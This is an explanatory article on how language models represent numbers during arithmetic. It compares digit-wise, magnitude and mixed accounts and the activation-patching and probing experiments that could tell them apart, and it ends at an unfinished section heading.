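# Digits or magnitude: what interventions show about how language models represent numbers in arithmetic

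## How a model handles a sum, and what an intervention changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Given "36+59=", a capable model continues with 95 in one step, without written working. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) measured 96% accuracy on sums of this kind, with both numbers between 0 and 100, for Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta. Nobody programmed column addition into the model, which learned to add from text. It adds using long lists of unlabelled numbers, so reading those lists doesn't directly show how it represents 36, 59 and 95.

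There are two main accounts. On the digit-wise account, the network holds a separate variable for each decimal digit. It finds the 9 in the tens place and the 5 in the units place roughly as a schoolchild does, carrying a 1 from 6 + 9. On the magnitude account, the network holds a single quantity, a position on a scale where 95 is next to 94 and 96 and far from 15. A network could also combine the two, with a rough magnitude that narrows the answer to the nineties and something more digit-like that fixes the last place. Much of the disagreement is about where exactness comes from, because a digit is already exact, while a position on a scale must be read very finely to separate 95 from 94.

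Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, test such accounts by changing an internal state partway through the calculation and checking whether and how the answer changes. Understanding these experiments requires some knowledge of what the internal states are.

### From prompt to answer

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the model receives it, and model families differ in how they cut numbers. Llama 3 has one token for every number from 0 to 999, so 36 is a single token. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), 99 and 100 take one token each in Llama 3, but two and three tokens respectively in Gemma and Qwen.

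Both schemes are in current use. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) gives token counts, measured in September 2026, for two of Anthropic's Claude models. The counts fit a scheme that groups digits in threes from the left. That scheme splits 1234 into 123 and 4, so the tokens do not line up with the columns of a written sum. This seems to affect performance in practice, since *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which grouping from the right, or splitting into single digits, improved arithmetic.

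Tokenisation matters to the question of digits or magnitude in two ways. First, a model with single-digit tokens receives digits as input, whereas Llama 3 has to learn any digit structure it uses, so finding such structure there is more interesting. Second, Llama 3 emits a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to compute every digit before it writes anything, while Gemma can write the hundreds digit and leave the rest for later steps. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) shows the effect with probes, small models trained to read a quantity from an internal state. The probes recovered all three digits of the result from Llama 3, but in Gemma and Mistral, at the moment of writing the hundreds digit, they recovered the units digit less than 24% of the time. The answer represented inside Llama 3 is therefore a whole number, while inside Gemma it is mostly one digit. Partly for this reason,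 much of the evidence comes from Llama. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) left Gemma and Qwen out of the arithmetic part of one of the two tracks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because these models split numbers into digits.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama-3-8B). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens at each token position as a running total. Writing $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and leaving out a rescaling step, each layer makes two additions:

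$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

The running total is called the *residual stream*. At each position, attention adds a weighted mixture of information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get one score, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

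The answer to "36+59=" depends on the vector at the equals sign. The 36 and the 59 are at earlier positions, and information about them can reach that vector only through attention. Researchers can therefore determine precisely where and when that information arrives.

### Reading a state and changing it

The easiest way to look for digits is to train a probe. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained linear probes on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, and they could read digit-by-digit sums and carry signals from its middle layers. This supports the digit-wise account less than it seems to. A probe is a separate model, so its success shows that the information is present in the state, but not whether the later layers use it. This problem is worse when each number is a single token. The identity of the token 36 already fixes its tens digit, its parity and the fact that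 it is a perfect square, so a strong enough probe could read any of these from any state that identifies the number.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle at the token that names the month, but apparently doesn't use this circle to answer "what month is six months after August?" Interventions indicate that the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February.

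To find out what the network uses, one has to change an internal state and see whether the output changes. *Activation patching* does this with two prompts. The experimenter runs the source prompt and stores an internal state, then runs the base prompt, overwrites the matching state with the stored one, and lets the remaining layers finish. Suppose the base is "12+30=" and the source is "36+59=". If overwriting the vector at the equals sign after some layer changes the output from 42 to 95, that vector held whatever the later layers needed to produce the source's answer. If the output stays at 42, the later layers got the answer from somewhere else. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where that information is held. Mueller and colleagues note that the technique is also called *interchange intervention* or *resampling ablation*, and that its advantage over using noise or zeros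 is that the network receives only values it would really produce.

Overwriting a whole vector is blunt, since it replaces everything the vector holds. A *subspace intervention* replaces only a part:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R\,(R^{T} h_{\text{source}} - R^{T} h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the vectors from the two runs, and $R$ is a matrix whose $k$ columns are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Multiplying by $R^{T}$ gives a vector's coordinates along these $k$ directions. The bracket is the difference between source and base in these coordinates. Multiplying by $R$ converts that difference back into a vector with the original number of dimensions, which the experimenter adds to the base. The result matches the source along the chosen directions and the base along every direction at right angles to them. When $k$ equals the number of dimensions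 in the vector, the formula reduces to an ordinary whole-state patch.

Interventions target directions rather than individual neurons because a single neuron can hold a blend of several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example. A network with two hidden neurons computes "p and q" perfectly, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so p and q lie along axes that don't match the neurons. Swapping one neuron's value between runs gives the wrong answer for some pairs of runs, while swapping values along axes turned back by 20 degrees gives the right answer for every pair.

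Their method for finding such axes is *distributed alignment search* (DAS). It starts from a hypothesis written as a small causal model, for instance "take the first number, take the second number, add them". This model predicts how the output should change when one of its variables changes. If the first number from "36+59=" is swapped into "12+30=", the output should be 36 + 30 = 66. DAS then adjusts $R$ by gradient descent, over many pairs of prompts, until the swap makes the network produce the predicted outputs. This changes only the choice of directions, not the network's weights. The experimenter chooses the number of directions (Feucht and colleagues tried up to 16 for addition).

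The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothesised carry variable. The base 17+25 carries a 1 and the source 30+47 does not, so replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the output from 42 to 32, and only 32 counts as a success.

A subspace can have a high IIA and still not encode the variable it appears to encode. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by one word. Using DAS, they found a subspace that behaved like a variable for "this word implies that word" in 100% of swaps. But they could split the subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each encoding the identity of one word. The model had stored the two words, without a separate representation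 of the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace that behaves like the sum of 36 and 59 may hold the two numbers before they are added.

Many studies use a graded score instead of exact answers. The *logit difference* is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of another, here the answer the patch should produce minus the base's own answer. *Test, then Route* (2026) turns it into a fraction:

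$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

A logit-difference score of zero means that the patch did nothing, and a score of one means that the patched run prefers the source's answer as strongly as the source run does. This score captures partial effects that exact-answer scoring misses, but it compares only two candidate answers. Suppose a patch should turn 42 into 66, and the model now ranks 65 first, 66 second and 42 far below. The patch scores high on logit difference but fails exact-answer scoring. The strict score is the right one for a dispute about exactness, although the 65, which neither score records, may be the most informative result. A patch can also wreck the model's output. *Test, then Route*, whose task has two possible labels, guards against this by counting a change of answer only when the two labels together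 keep at least 30% of the probability.

### Where the sum gets made

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) produced the first substantial map of arithmetic in a language model. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, using questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" The numbers went up to 300, and GPT-J's tokeniser keeps each one as a single token. At each layer and position, they patched only what one attention block or one MLP adds to the residual stream, rather than the full state, which let them identify what each block contributed.

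They scored each swap by its *indirect effect*. With $r$ for the source's answer, $r'$ for the base's answer, $P$ for probabilities before the swap and $P^*$ for probabilities after it,

$$IE = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right]$$

The score rises when the source's answer gains probability and when the base's answer loses it. Both terms are relative changes, so a source answer that climbs from 0.1% to 1% adds 9 to the bracket even though the model would still output a different answer. A large effect therefore shows that a block matters, but not that the swap changed the model's answer.

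Three places stood out: the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers, attention at the last position in layers 11 to 18, and MLPs at the last position around layer 20. A natural explanation is that attention brings the numbers to the end of the prompt and the MLPs there add them. Stolfo and colleagues tested this by repeating the swaps with pairs of questions that have different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a block that carries the numbers should still have an effect, but swapping one that carries the result should have almost none, because both results are 32. The effect of the late MLPs fell dramatically, while the effect of attention stayed about the same.

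Fine-tuning gave some further support. GPT-J answered fewer than 10% of three-number questions correctly, so the researchers trained a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on a small set of them until it reached about 40% accuracy. The strong effect of the late MLPs at the last position appeared only after this training. This is what one would expect if those MLPs carry out the arithmetic, though at 40% accuracy the model still had limited arithmetic ability to explain.

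Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, made a much sharper distinction, using whole-state patches and exact scoring. Yan tested the base version of Llama-3-8B on prompts of the form "Calculate: a+b = ", with sums from 200 to 999 so that every answer was a single token. Without patching, the model got about 99% right. Yan paired prompts that had different sums and that the model answered correctly, then overwrote one prompt's states with those of the other, the source, either at the last position alone or at every position except the last. A patch succeeded only if the model then printed the source's exact sum.

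Patching the last position transferred the source's answer 0% of the time at every layer up to 16, and 100% of the time from layer 17 on. Patching all the other positions transferred it about 99% of the time up to layer 16 and about 0% afterwards. Patching the last position fails up to layer 16 because later attention still copies the base's numbers from their original positions. From layer 17 on, the answer depends only on the last position.

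If that is right, the model should not need attention once the numbers have arrived. Yan tested this by setting the output of attention to zero in every layer from some starting layer to the last. Yan writes that accuracy is essentially unchanged when the zeroing starts at layer 17 or later, but the accompanying table gives accuracy of about 0% when it starts at layer 17 and at least 99.9% when it starts at layer 18. The paper refers readers to the appendix for the full curve of accuracy against starting layer, but the appendix has only the curve for the patching experiment. It also numbers the last layer 31, while the main text numbers it 32.

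The table is more likely to be right than the text. A state that transfers nothing after layer 16 and everything after layer 17 must have received crucial information in layer 17, and only attention can bring information from other positions. A counting error in the text would explain the discrepancy, since layer 17 counted from zero is layer 18 counted from one.

Independent evidence comes from Mamidanna and colleagues, who reduced the communication between positions in the same model to the minimum it needed to add. In the early layers, they replaced the state at each position with its average over many prompts that had the same token there, which preserves the token's identity but removes anything specific to the rest of the prompt. They then let the last position attend to the others for only a few layers. Layers 16 and 17, counting from one, were enough (15 and 16 counting from zero).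 Reduced in this way, the model kept 99.5% of its correct answers on sums of three numbers and 85% on sums of two. In the intact model, cutting the last position off from the numbers in layer 16 alone caused a large drop on every task they tried, and doing so in layer 17 alone hurt all but two. These results fit Yan's table, in which the model needs attention in layer 17 but not from layer 18 on.

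The transfer also needs surprisingly few attention heads, the units in each layer that attend to tokens independently of one another. The two layers have 64 heads in total. Mamidanna and colleagues removed nearly 60 of them, and the model still kept 95% accuracy on sums of three numbers. In one example, three of the remaining heads each attended to one number.

It is less clear how far this location generalises. The pared-down model kept less than 1% of its correct answers when the same additions were written as a word problem about cookies or as a line of Python, so those prompts must require additional components. Yan found the boundary in one model, using single-token answers, and expects that it may move or blur with other tokenisers and multi-token answers.

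### What a location leaves open

Yan's patching experiment shows that from the switch at layer 17 on, the last position holds everything the model needs to produce the sum. It does not show that the model has already added the numbers, although Yan's name for the switch, the "result-writing boundary", suggests that it has. If the vector at the last position held 36 and 59 side by side, not yet added, moving it into another run would still produce 95, because the remaining MLPs would do the addition there. This is the earlier worry about pairs stored side by side, and it is plausible here because Feucht and colleagues place the addition itself in the MLP of layer 18 in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

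Whole-state patching has a harder limit that no improvement in the map would remove. If we move the state at the last position late in the run of "36+59=", when the sum is certainly there, into the run of "12+30=", the model prints 95. On the digit-wise account, the patch carried over a 9 and a 5, and on the magnitude account, it carried over the position 95 on a scale. Both accounts predict the same output for every pair of prompts, because the patch moves the whole state, including the number in whatever form it takes. The same-result control does not help either, since two results of 32 have the same digits as well as the same size.

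To distinguish between the accounts, an experiment must change only part of the model's state, for example by swapping it along a few directions or by editing a single digit of the answer, which Yan also attempts. The experiment must also use numbers for which changing a digit and changing the magnitude would lead to different answers.

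## Predictions that separate digits from magnitude

To find numbers on which the accounts disagree, researchers need to write each account as a causal model and work out the answer it predicts after a swap. The steps by which the causal model reaches that answer don't affect interchange intervention accuracy, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*.

### Three causal models of one sum

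The digit-wise account is column addition. Adapting the notation of *The Lookahead Limitation* to two numbers $a$ and $b$, and counting columns from 0 at the units place,

$$T_i = a_i + b_i + c_i, \qquad s_i = T_i \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \lfloor T_i / 10 \rfloor$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in column $i$, $c_i$ is the carry into that column (zero for the units), and $s_i$ is the digit of the answer. For 36 + 59, the units column sums to $T_0 = 15$ and the tens column to $T_1 = 3 + 5 + 1 = 9$. Once both digits of the answer have been computed, changing one does not change the other. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) defends this view, reporting separate circuits for separate digit positions.

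In the magnitude account, the network computes one variable, $m = a + b + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise it adds, and rounds $m$ to the nearest whole number at the end. To print 95, it needs $m$ to be between 94.5 and 95.5, which requires high precision. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) gives the example of 120, which a 1% error can turn into 121. A 1% error in a single digit would not change that digit.

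The mixed account has two variables, a rough magnitude and an exact last digit:

$$M = a + b + \varepsilon, \qquad u = (a_0 + b_0) \bmod 10$$

The answer is the number ending in $u$ that is nearest to $M$. The noise $\varepsilon$ can now be much larger. Consecutive numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the nearest one is the right answer as long as $M$ is off by less than 5. With $u = 5$, an $M$ of 91 or 99 gives 95.

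This account has no carry variable because $M$ already includes the carried ten. In 36 + 59, the last-digit rule keeps only the 5 from 6 + 9 = 15, but the sum is still about 95 whether or not anything splits 15 into a ten and a 5.

This requires $M$ to be more precise than the tens digits alone. If the network estimated the size of the answer as 30 + 50, the true sum could be anything from 80 to 98. That range includes both 85 and 95, and in column addition the carry decides between them. The mixed account avoids the carry only if the rough sum also depends on the units digits, at least enough to reflect that 6 and 9 are both large. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add in roughly this way, along two pathways.

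### Swapping only the last digit

Suppose the base prompt is "17+31=", with answer 48, and the source prompt is "30+51=", with answer 81. The model writes 48 as a single token, as Llama 3 does. The experimenter has found directions at the last position that seem to hold the last digit of the answer. After the network has done the addition, the experimenter replaces the base's values along those directions with the source's and changes nothing else.

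On the digit-wise account, the units variable changes from 8 to 1 and the tens variable stays at 4, so the model should print 41.

On the mixed account, the model still represents a rough magnitude near 48 but now represents the last digit as 1. The nearest numbers ending in 1 are 41, which is 7 away from 48, and 51, which is 3 away, so the model should print 51. The tens digit would change even though the swap did not act on it.

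On the magnitude account there is no separate last digit to swap. Directions that seem to hold one would really hold some fraction $\lambda$ of the magnitude (possibly none), and swapping them would move the answer part of the way to the source's:

$$48 + \lambda\,(81 - 48) = 48 + 33\lambda$$

This gives a value somewhere between 48 and 81, depending on how much of the magnitude the directions caught.

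A partial magnitude swap with $\lambda = 1/11$ would also produce 51, since 51 is between 48 and 81. A single 51 therefore rules out the digit-wise account but doesn't establish the mixed one. A second pair, with base answer 42 and source answer 89, can distinguish the mixed account from a partial magnitude swap. The digit-wise account predicts 49. The mixed account predicts 39, the number nearest to 42 that ends in 9, while a partial magnitude swap can't move the answer below 42, away from the source.

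| Base answer | Source answer | Digit-wise account | Mixed account | Partial magnitude swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 81 | 41 | 51 | between 48 and 81 |
| 42 | 89 | 49 | 39 | between 42 and 89 |
| 43 | 86 | 46 | 46 | between 43 and 86 |

An experimenter who got 46 every time from the pair 43 and 86 would learn almost nothing about which account is right. Replacing the 3 in 43 with a 6 gives 46, which is also the nearest number to 43 that ends in 6 and is about 7% of the way from 43 to 86.

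To separate the digit-wise and mixed accounts, the last digits of the base and source answers should differ by at least 6. Let $d$ be the source answer's last digit minus the base answer's, so a base answer of 48 and a source answer of 81 give $d = 1 - 8 = -7$. The digit-wise account always predicts the base answer plus $d$. The mixed account predicts the same number when $d$ is from −4 to 4. When $d$ is above 5 or below −5, another number with the same last digit is closer to the base answer, and the mixed account predicts that number, which is 10 away from the digit-wise prediction. When $d$ is ±5, two numbers are equally close, so the mixed account makes no firm prediction.

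Pairs whose units digits differ more are better for separating the accounts. For 48 and 81, the halfway point between the candidates 41 and 51 is 46, so a rough magnitude of 45 would yield 41 and look like a digit-wise result. For 49 and 80, the candidates are 40 and 50 and the halfway point is 45, which leaves more room for error. If the mixed account is right and the magnitude is fairly noisy, answers ten away from the digit-wise prediction should therefore become more common as the difference between the units digits rises from 6 to 9. On the digit-wise account, they should be rare throughout.

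Randomly chosen pairs are a poor way to separate the digit-wise and mixed accounts. If last digits are evenly spread, only 20 of the 100 possible combinations differ by 6 or more, and another 10 differ by exactly 5. A network that worked entirely as the mixed account describes would therefore give the digit-wise account's answer in 70% to 80% of random swaps, which would make the digit-wise account look well supported even though it was false.

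A pair can also go wrong in two other ways. First, the source's answer may be one of the predictions. If the base is 48 and the source is 51, a swap that accidentally transfers the whole answer looks like a success for the mixed account. Second, the source may carry when the base doesn't. The sums 36 + 45 and 30 + 51 both equal 81, but the units column of 36 + 45 adds up to 11. If the swapped directions hold that column sum, and the network hasn't finished the tens column, the swap also transfers a carry. The tens column of 17 + 31 then becomes 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so the digit-wise account predicts 51, as the mixed account does. Using sources and bases whose units columns both carry, or both don't, avoids this.

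The reverse swap, which replaces everything about the answer except its last digit, is also worth doing. The digit-wise account predicts 88. The mixed account predicts 78, because the model would have a magnitude near 81 and a last digit of 8.

In all of these tests the experimenter needs to record what the model printed, since a logit difference between 41 and 48 would miss an answer of 51. One way to track other answers is the method of Muratore and Mathis, in which the experimenter lists the candidate answers in advance and measures how the model divides its probability among them and how much the whole list receives. For the worked example the list would be 41, 48, 51 and 81. A low total would mean that the model had put most of its probability on answers that none of the sharp predictions covers, such as 60, and a partial magnitude swap would be the first explanation to consider.

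### Digit circles and base-10 waves

In practice, researchers look for these abstract variables in particular geometric forms, where the digit-wise and magnitude accounts are harder to distinguish than their names suggest.

Levy and Geva represent each decimal digit $t$ as a point on its own circle:

$$\text{circle}_{10}(t) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right]$$

Consecutive digits are 36 degrees apart. For 48, the tens digit is at 4 × 36 = 144 degrees on the tens circle, and the units digit is at 8 × 36 = 288 degrees on the units circle.

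Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead build a representation from the whole number $a$:

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a helix, because it combines a line with several circles. Each sine and cosine pair is a base-10 wave, and it also gives an angle, 360 degrees times $a/T$.

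The wave of period 10 is the same as the units circle. At 48 the wave has made 4.8 turns, so it is at 288 degrees, which is also the position of the digit 8 on the units circle. The two match for every number because each ten adds one full turn.

The period-100 wave differs from the tens circle. For a two-digit number with tens digit $t$ and units digit $u$, the wave's angle is $36t + 3.6u$ degrees, while the angle on the tens circle is $36t$. At 48, for example, the wave is at 172.8 degrees and the tens circle is at 144. The angle on the tens circle is the same from 40 to 49 and then jumps 36 degrees at 50, so 49 is as far from 50 as 40 is. The wave's angle increases by 3.6 degrees with every number, which puts 49 close to 50. The period-100 wave therefore represents magnitude that wraps around at 100, and together with the period-10 wave it provides exactly what the mixed account requires.

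Many edits would give the same result whether a model represents digits or magnitude. Adding 5 to the tens digit of 48, modulo 10, rotates the tens circle by half a turn and gives 98. Adding 50 to the number, modulo 100, rotates the period-100 wave by half a turn and also gives 98. The waves of period 2, 5 and 10 don't change, because 50 is a multiple of all three. A half turn that changes 48 to 98 is therefore equally good evidence for either form. Levy and Geva's digit flips are half turns of this kind. Smaller whole steps have the same problem, since adding 1 to the tens digit is the same as adding 10 to the number modulo 100. A turn of 18 degrees would be more informative, because it would add 5 to a number on the wave, taking 48 to about 53, but would leave a tens digit halfway between 4 and 5.

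Probe accuracy doesn't distinguish digits from magnitude either. Levy and Geva trained circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and these recovered every digit of a number correctly in 91% and 92% of cases, averaged over layers from the third on. But a circular probe could recover the tens digit from a period-100 wave alone. The wave leads the tens circle by between 0 and 32.4 degrees. If the probe subtracts 16.2 degrees, the middle of that range, its reading is always within 16.2 degrees of the correct digit. Digits are 36 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest one gives the correct digit as long as there is little noise.

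Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents sums on waves of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The period-100 wave alone gives every number below 100 its own angle, but they repeat an explanation from earlier work that the shorter waves help the model tell nearby numbers apart. For example, 48 and 49 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 wave but on opposite sides of the period-2 wave. To check this explanation, they set two neurons to zero, one that responds to even sums and one that responds to odd sums. Probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The mixed account predicts this, because it holds that the long waves give the approximate value and the short waves pick out the exact number.

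Still, finding a short wave is not enough to support the mixed account, which needs the exact last digit of each number. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found waves of period 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 wave, but a linear probe read the last digit from its number embeddings no better than chance. With the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to scatter, because the *average* position of numbers ending in 8 can differ from that of numbers ending in 7 even when the individual numbers overlap too much for a line to separate them.

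### What wrong answers suggest

A model's ordinary errors provide some evidence about the three accounts, even without changes to its internal states. Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, and found that most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one incorrect digit, often not the units digit. In one of their examples, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to output 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern, though it took longer sums to produce enough errors to study.

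This is strong evidence against a plain number line. If the model represented a number as a single magnitude with some noise, small errors would be the most common, and 834 would be a more likely mistake than 823. Larger noise wouldn't explain the pattern either. Noise wide enough to produce errors of 100 would produce errors of 99 and 101 about as often, and only about one error in ten would be an exact multiple of 10.

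Levy and Geva conclude that the model represents numbers digit by digit, and the errors fit that account, since one wrong digit or one missed carry produces exactly this kind of mistake. The mixed account fits too. Suppose the correct answer is 833, and the model gets the last digit right but estimates the magnitude as 826. The nearest number ending in 3 is 823. When the magnitude is off by more than 5, the answer is therefore off by ten, and the last digit stays correct. Such an error usually changes only one digit, because adding ten affects the hundreds digit only when the tens digit is 9. The 80% figure therefore doesn't favour either account. Errors of exactly 100 are a bit harder to explain with the mixed account. They require the further assumption that the last *two* digits are sometimes accurate while the hundreds are rough, which waves of period 50 or 100 could make possible.

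The same paper has a second test that seems to me less friendly to any use of magnitude.

When asked which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, where the numbers differed in one digit (such as 121 and 171), Llama 3 8B was wrong on 6% of the pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. Even a very rough representation of magnitude should make 121 and 621 easier to tell apart than 121 and 122, yet the model's error rate was highest when the hundreds differed. Either the model doesn't use its rough representation of magnitude for this task, or something else about the question, perhaps its wording, causes many of the errors.

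Where errors of ten occur helps more in separating the two accounts than how many there are. On the mixed account, the answer is off by ten when the rough magnitude is off by more than 5, which should happen about equally often whatever the columns add up to. If mistaken carries cause the errors, they should cluster where the columns to the right only just produce a carry or only just miss one. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such clusters in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. It defines a *carry potential*, which is the total of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9 and the units column to 12, so the potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. The paper models the errors by assuming that the network estimates this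 potential with some noise and then rounds down, so a potential of 1.02 can easily be estimated as 0.99, which rounds down to 0 and loses the carry.

The off-by-one errors did cluster, occurring most often when the potential was close to a whole number and least often halfway between two whole numbers. The best-fitting noise level was about 0.05. This favours carries over the simple mixed account, at least in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time. But Wen and colleagues describe the carry as a small magnitude that the network has to round, rather than the exact 0 or 1 of column addition, so the carry account also involves approximation.

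Larger models make similar mistakes on long sums. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits each. Most errors were of two types. Either a digit was off by one because the column to its right added up to 9 or 10 and the model got the carry wrong, or the model shifted one of the numbers before adding, misaligning the columns. Together, these account for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1 and 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A shifted sum is very far from the correct answer, but its leading digits are exactly right for the shifted numbers, which is very hard to explain with a single magnitude. However, these models write long answers over many tokens, so their errors are only weak evidence of how a model produces 95 in one step.

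Errors in multiplication fit neither plain digits nor a plain number line. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit has the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A missed carry of one or a small slip along a number line would change the parity, and confusing one digit label with another would not favor digits of the same parity. Representing a digit as several waves could produce this pattern if the period-2 wave, which tracks parity, survived and the others failed. Bolton and colleagues found a weaker effect in two other Qwen models and none in Llama-3.2-3B or Gemma 4 E2B, though those last two got so few products right that other errors may have hidden it.

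## Shifting a number along a magnitude direction

If a model represents a number as a position on a scale, an experimenter should be able to shift that number up or down. To test this, the experimenter trains a linear probe to predict the number from the residual stream, treats the probe's weights as a direction, adds a multiple of that direction to the residual stream partway through a run, and checks the model's output. This method is convenient because it needs no source prompt, but the network might never produce a state like the edited one on its own.

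### Pushing a sum upwards

Zhu, Dai and Sui tried this on Mistral-7B, an open model that writes numbers one digit at a time. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), they first trained probes on addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Because these numbers cover such a wide range, each probe predicts the logarithm of the number:

$$\log_2 \hat{x} = W \cdot h + b$$

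Here $h$ is the state, $W$ is the list of weights the probe learns, and $b$ is a constant. The predictions tracked the true values very closely in every layer, but they were imprecise. Fewer than half came within 1% of the true number, a range that contains 129 whole numbers when the answer is 6455.

The edit adds a step of fixed length along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{W}{|W|}$$

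Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$, used the probe for the answer, and applied the edit at six consecutive layers for every token the model generated. The probe predicts a logarithm, so if its direction were the model's magnitude scale, a fixed step would multiply every answer by roughly the same factor. Checking this would have been a fairly demanding test.

Zhu and colleagues ran a test that was much easier to pass. On 1,000 sums of four-digit numbers, they counted a success whenever the edit made the model print a larger number. The success rate peaked at 73%, for layers 14 to 19, far above the rate when they instead added a rescaled copy of the state itself. Steps in the opposite direction lowered the answer, with a similar pattern across layers. So the direction affects the output. The same edit in layers 0 to 5 made the model print gibberish in their example, and in layers 25 to 30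 it changed nothing.

In their example, the model correctly answered 2936 + 3519 with 6455 without the edit, and printed 12515 with the edit in layers 14 to 19. This counts as a success, but so would any answer above 6455, such as 6456 or 99999. A model that writes digit by digit can give a larger answer just by raising the first digit or adding an extra one. The result is therefore compatible with a number sliding along a scale, but also with an edit that pushes some of the digits up.

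### Aiming at a particular number

To raise the probe's prediction by a chosen amount $\delta$, the smallest sufficient edit is

$$\Delta h = \delta \frac{W}{|W|^2}$$

After this edit, the probe gives exactly the intended value. Zhu and colleagues report that the model nevertheless went on printing the original answer.

Levy and Geva adapted the edit to Llama 3 8B as a baseline for their own method. They used prompts of the form "x+0=", in which the model only has to repeat x, and tried to make it print a specific different number. The edit succeeded in less than 1% of cases, while replacing x with a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time.

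This doesn't rule out a magnitude variable, because the direction that best predicts a number can differ from the direction the state moves when the number changes. Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first holds the number plus some unrelated quantity, and the second holds the unrelated quantity alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. Raising the number by 10 would move the state by (10, 0), but the smallest edit that raises the probe's prediction by 10 is (5, −5). A later layer that uses only the first coordinate would receive an increase of 5 instead of 10.

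In a related explanation, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the states for different numbers may lie on a curved surface. A straight step would then leave that surface, and the edit should rotate the state instead. Under either explanation, a failed edit is evidence only against the direction tested, and a better-chosen direction might work.

Another experiment in the same paper seems to me stronger evidence against the magnitude account. Mistral receives 5678 as four tokens, and a probe can estimate the whole number from the model's state at the last one. Zhu and colleagues ran the model on 9999 + 1234 and copied the layer-8 state at the last 9 to the position of the 8 in a run of 5678 + 1234. A probe could recover 9999 from the copied state. If the later layers took the first number's value from that position, the answer should have moved to 11233, or at least a long way towards it. The model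 printed 6913, which is 5679 + 1234.

Copying the state of any other digit also changed only that digit. The magnitude was present, but the model apparently treated the state as a single digit in its column. The published result covers only one worked sum and concerns an input rather than the answer, so it can't show how Mistral represents 6912 after the addition.

### How fine the scale would have to be

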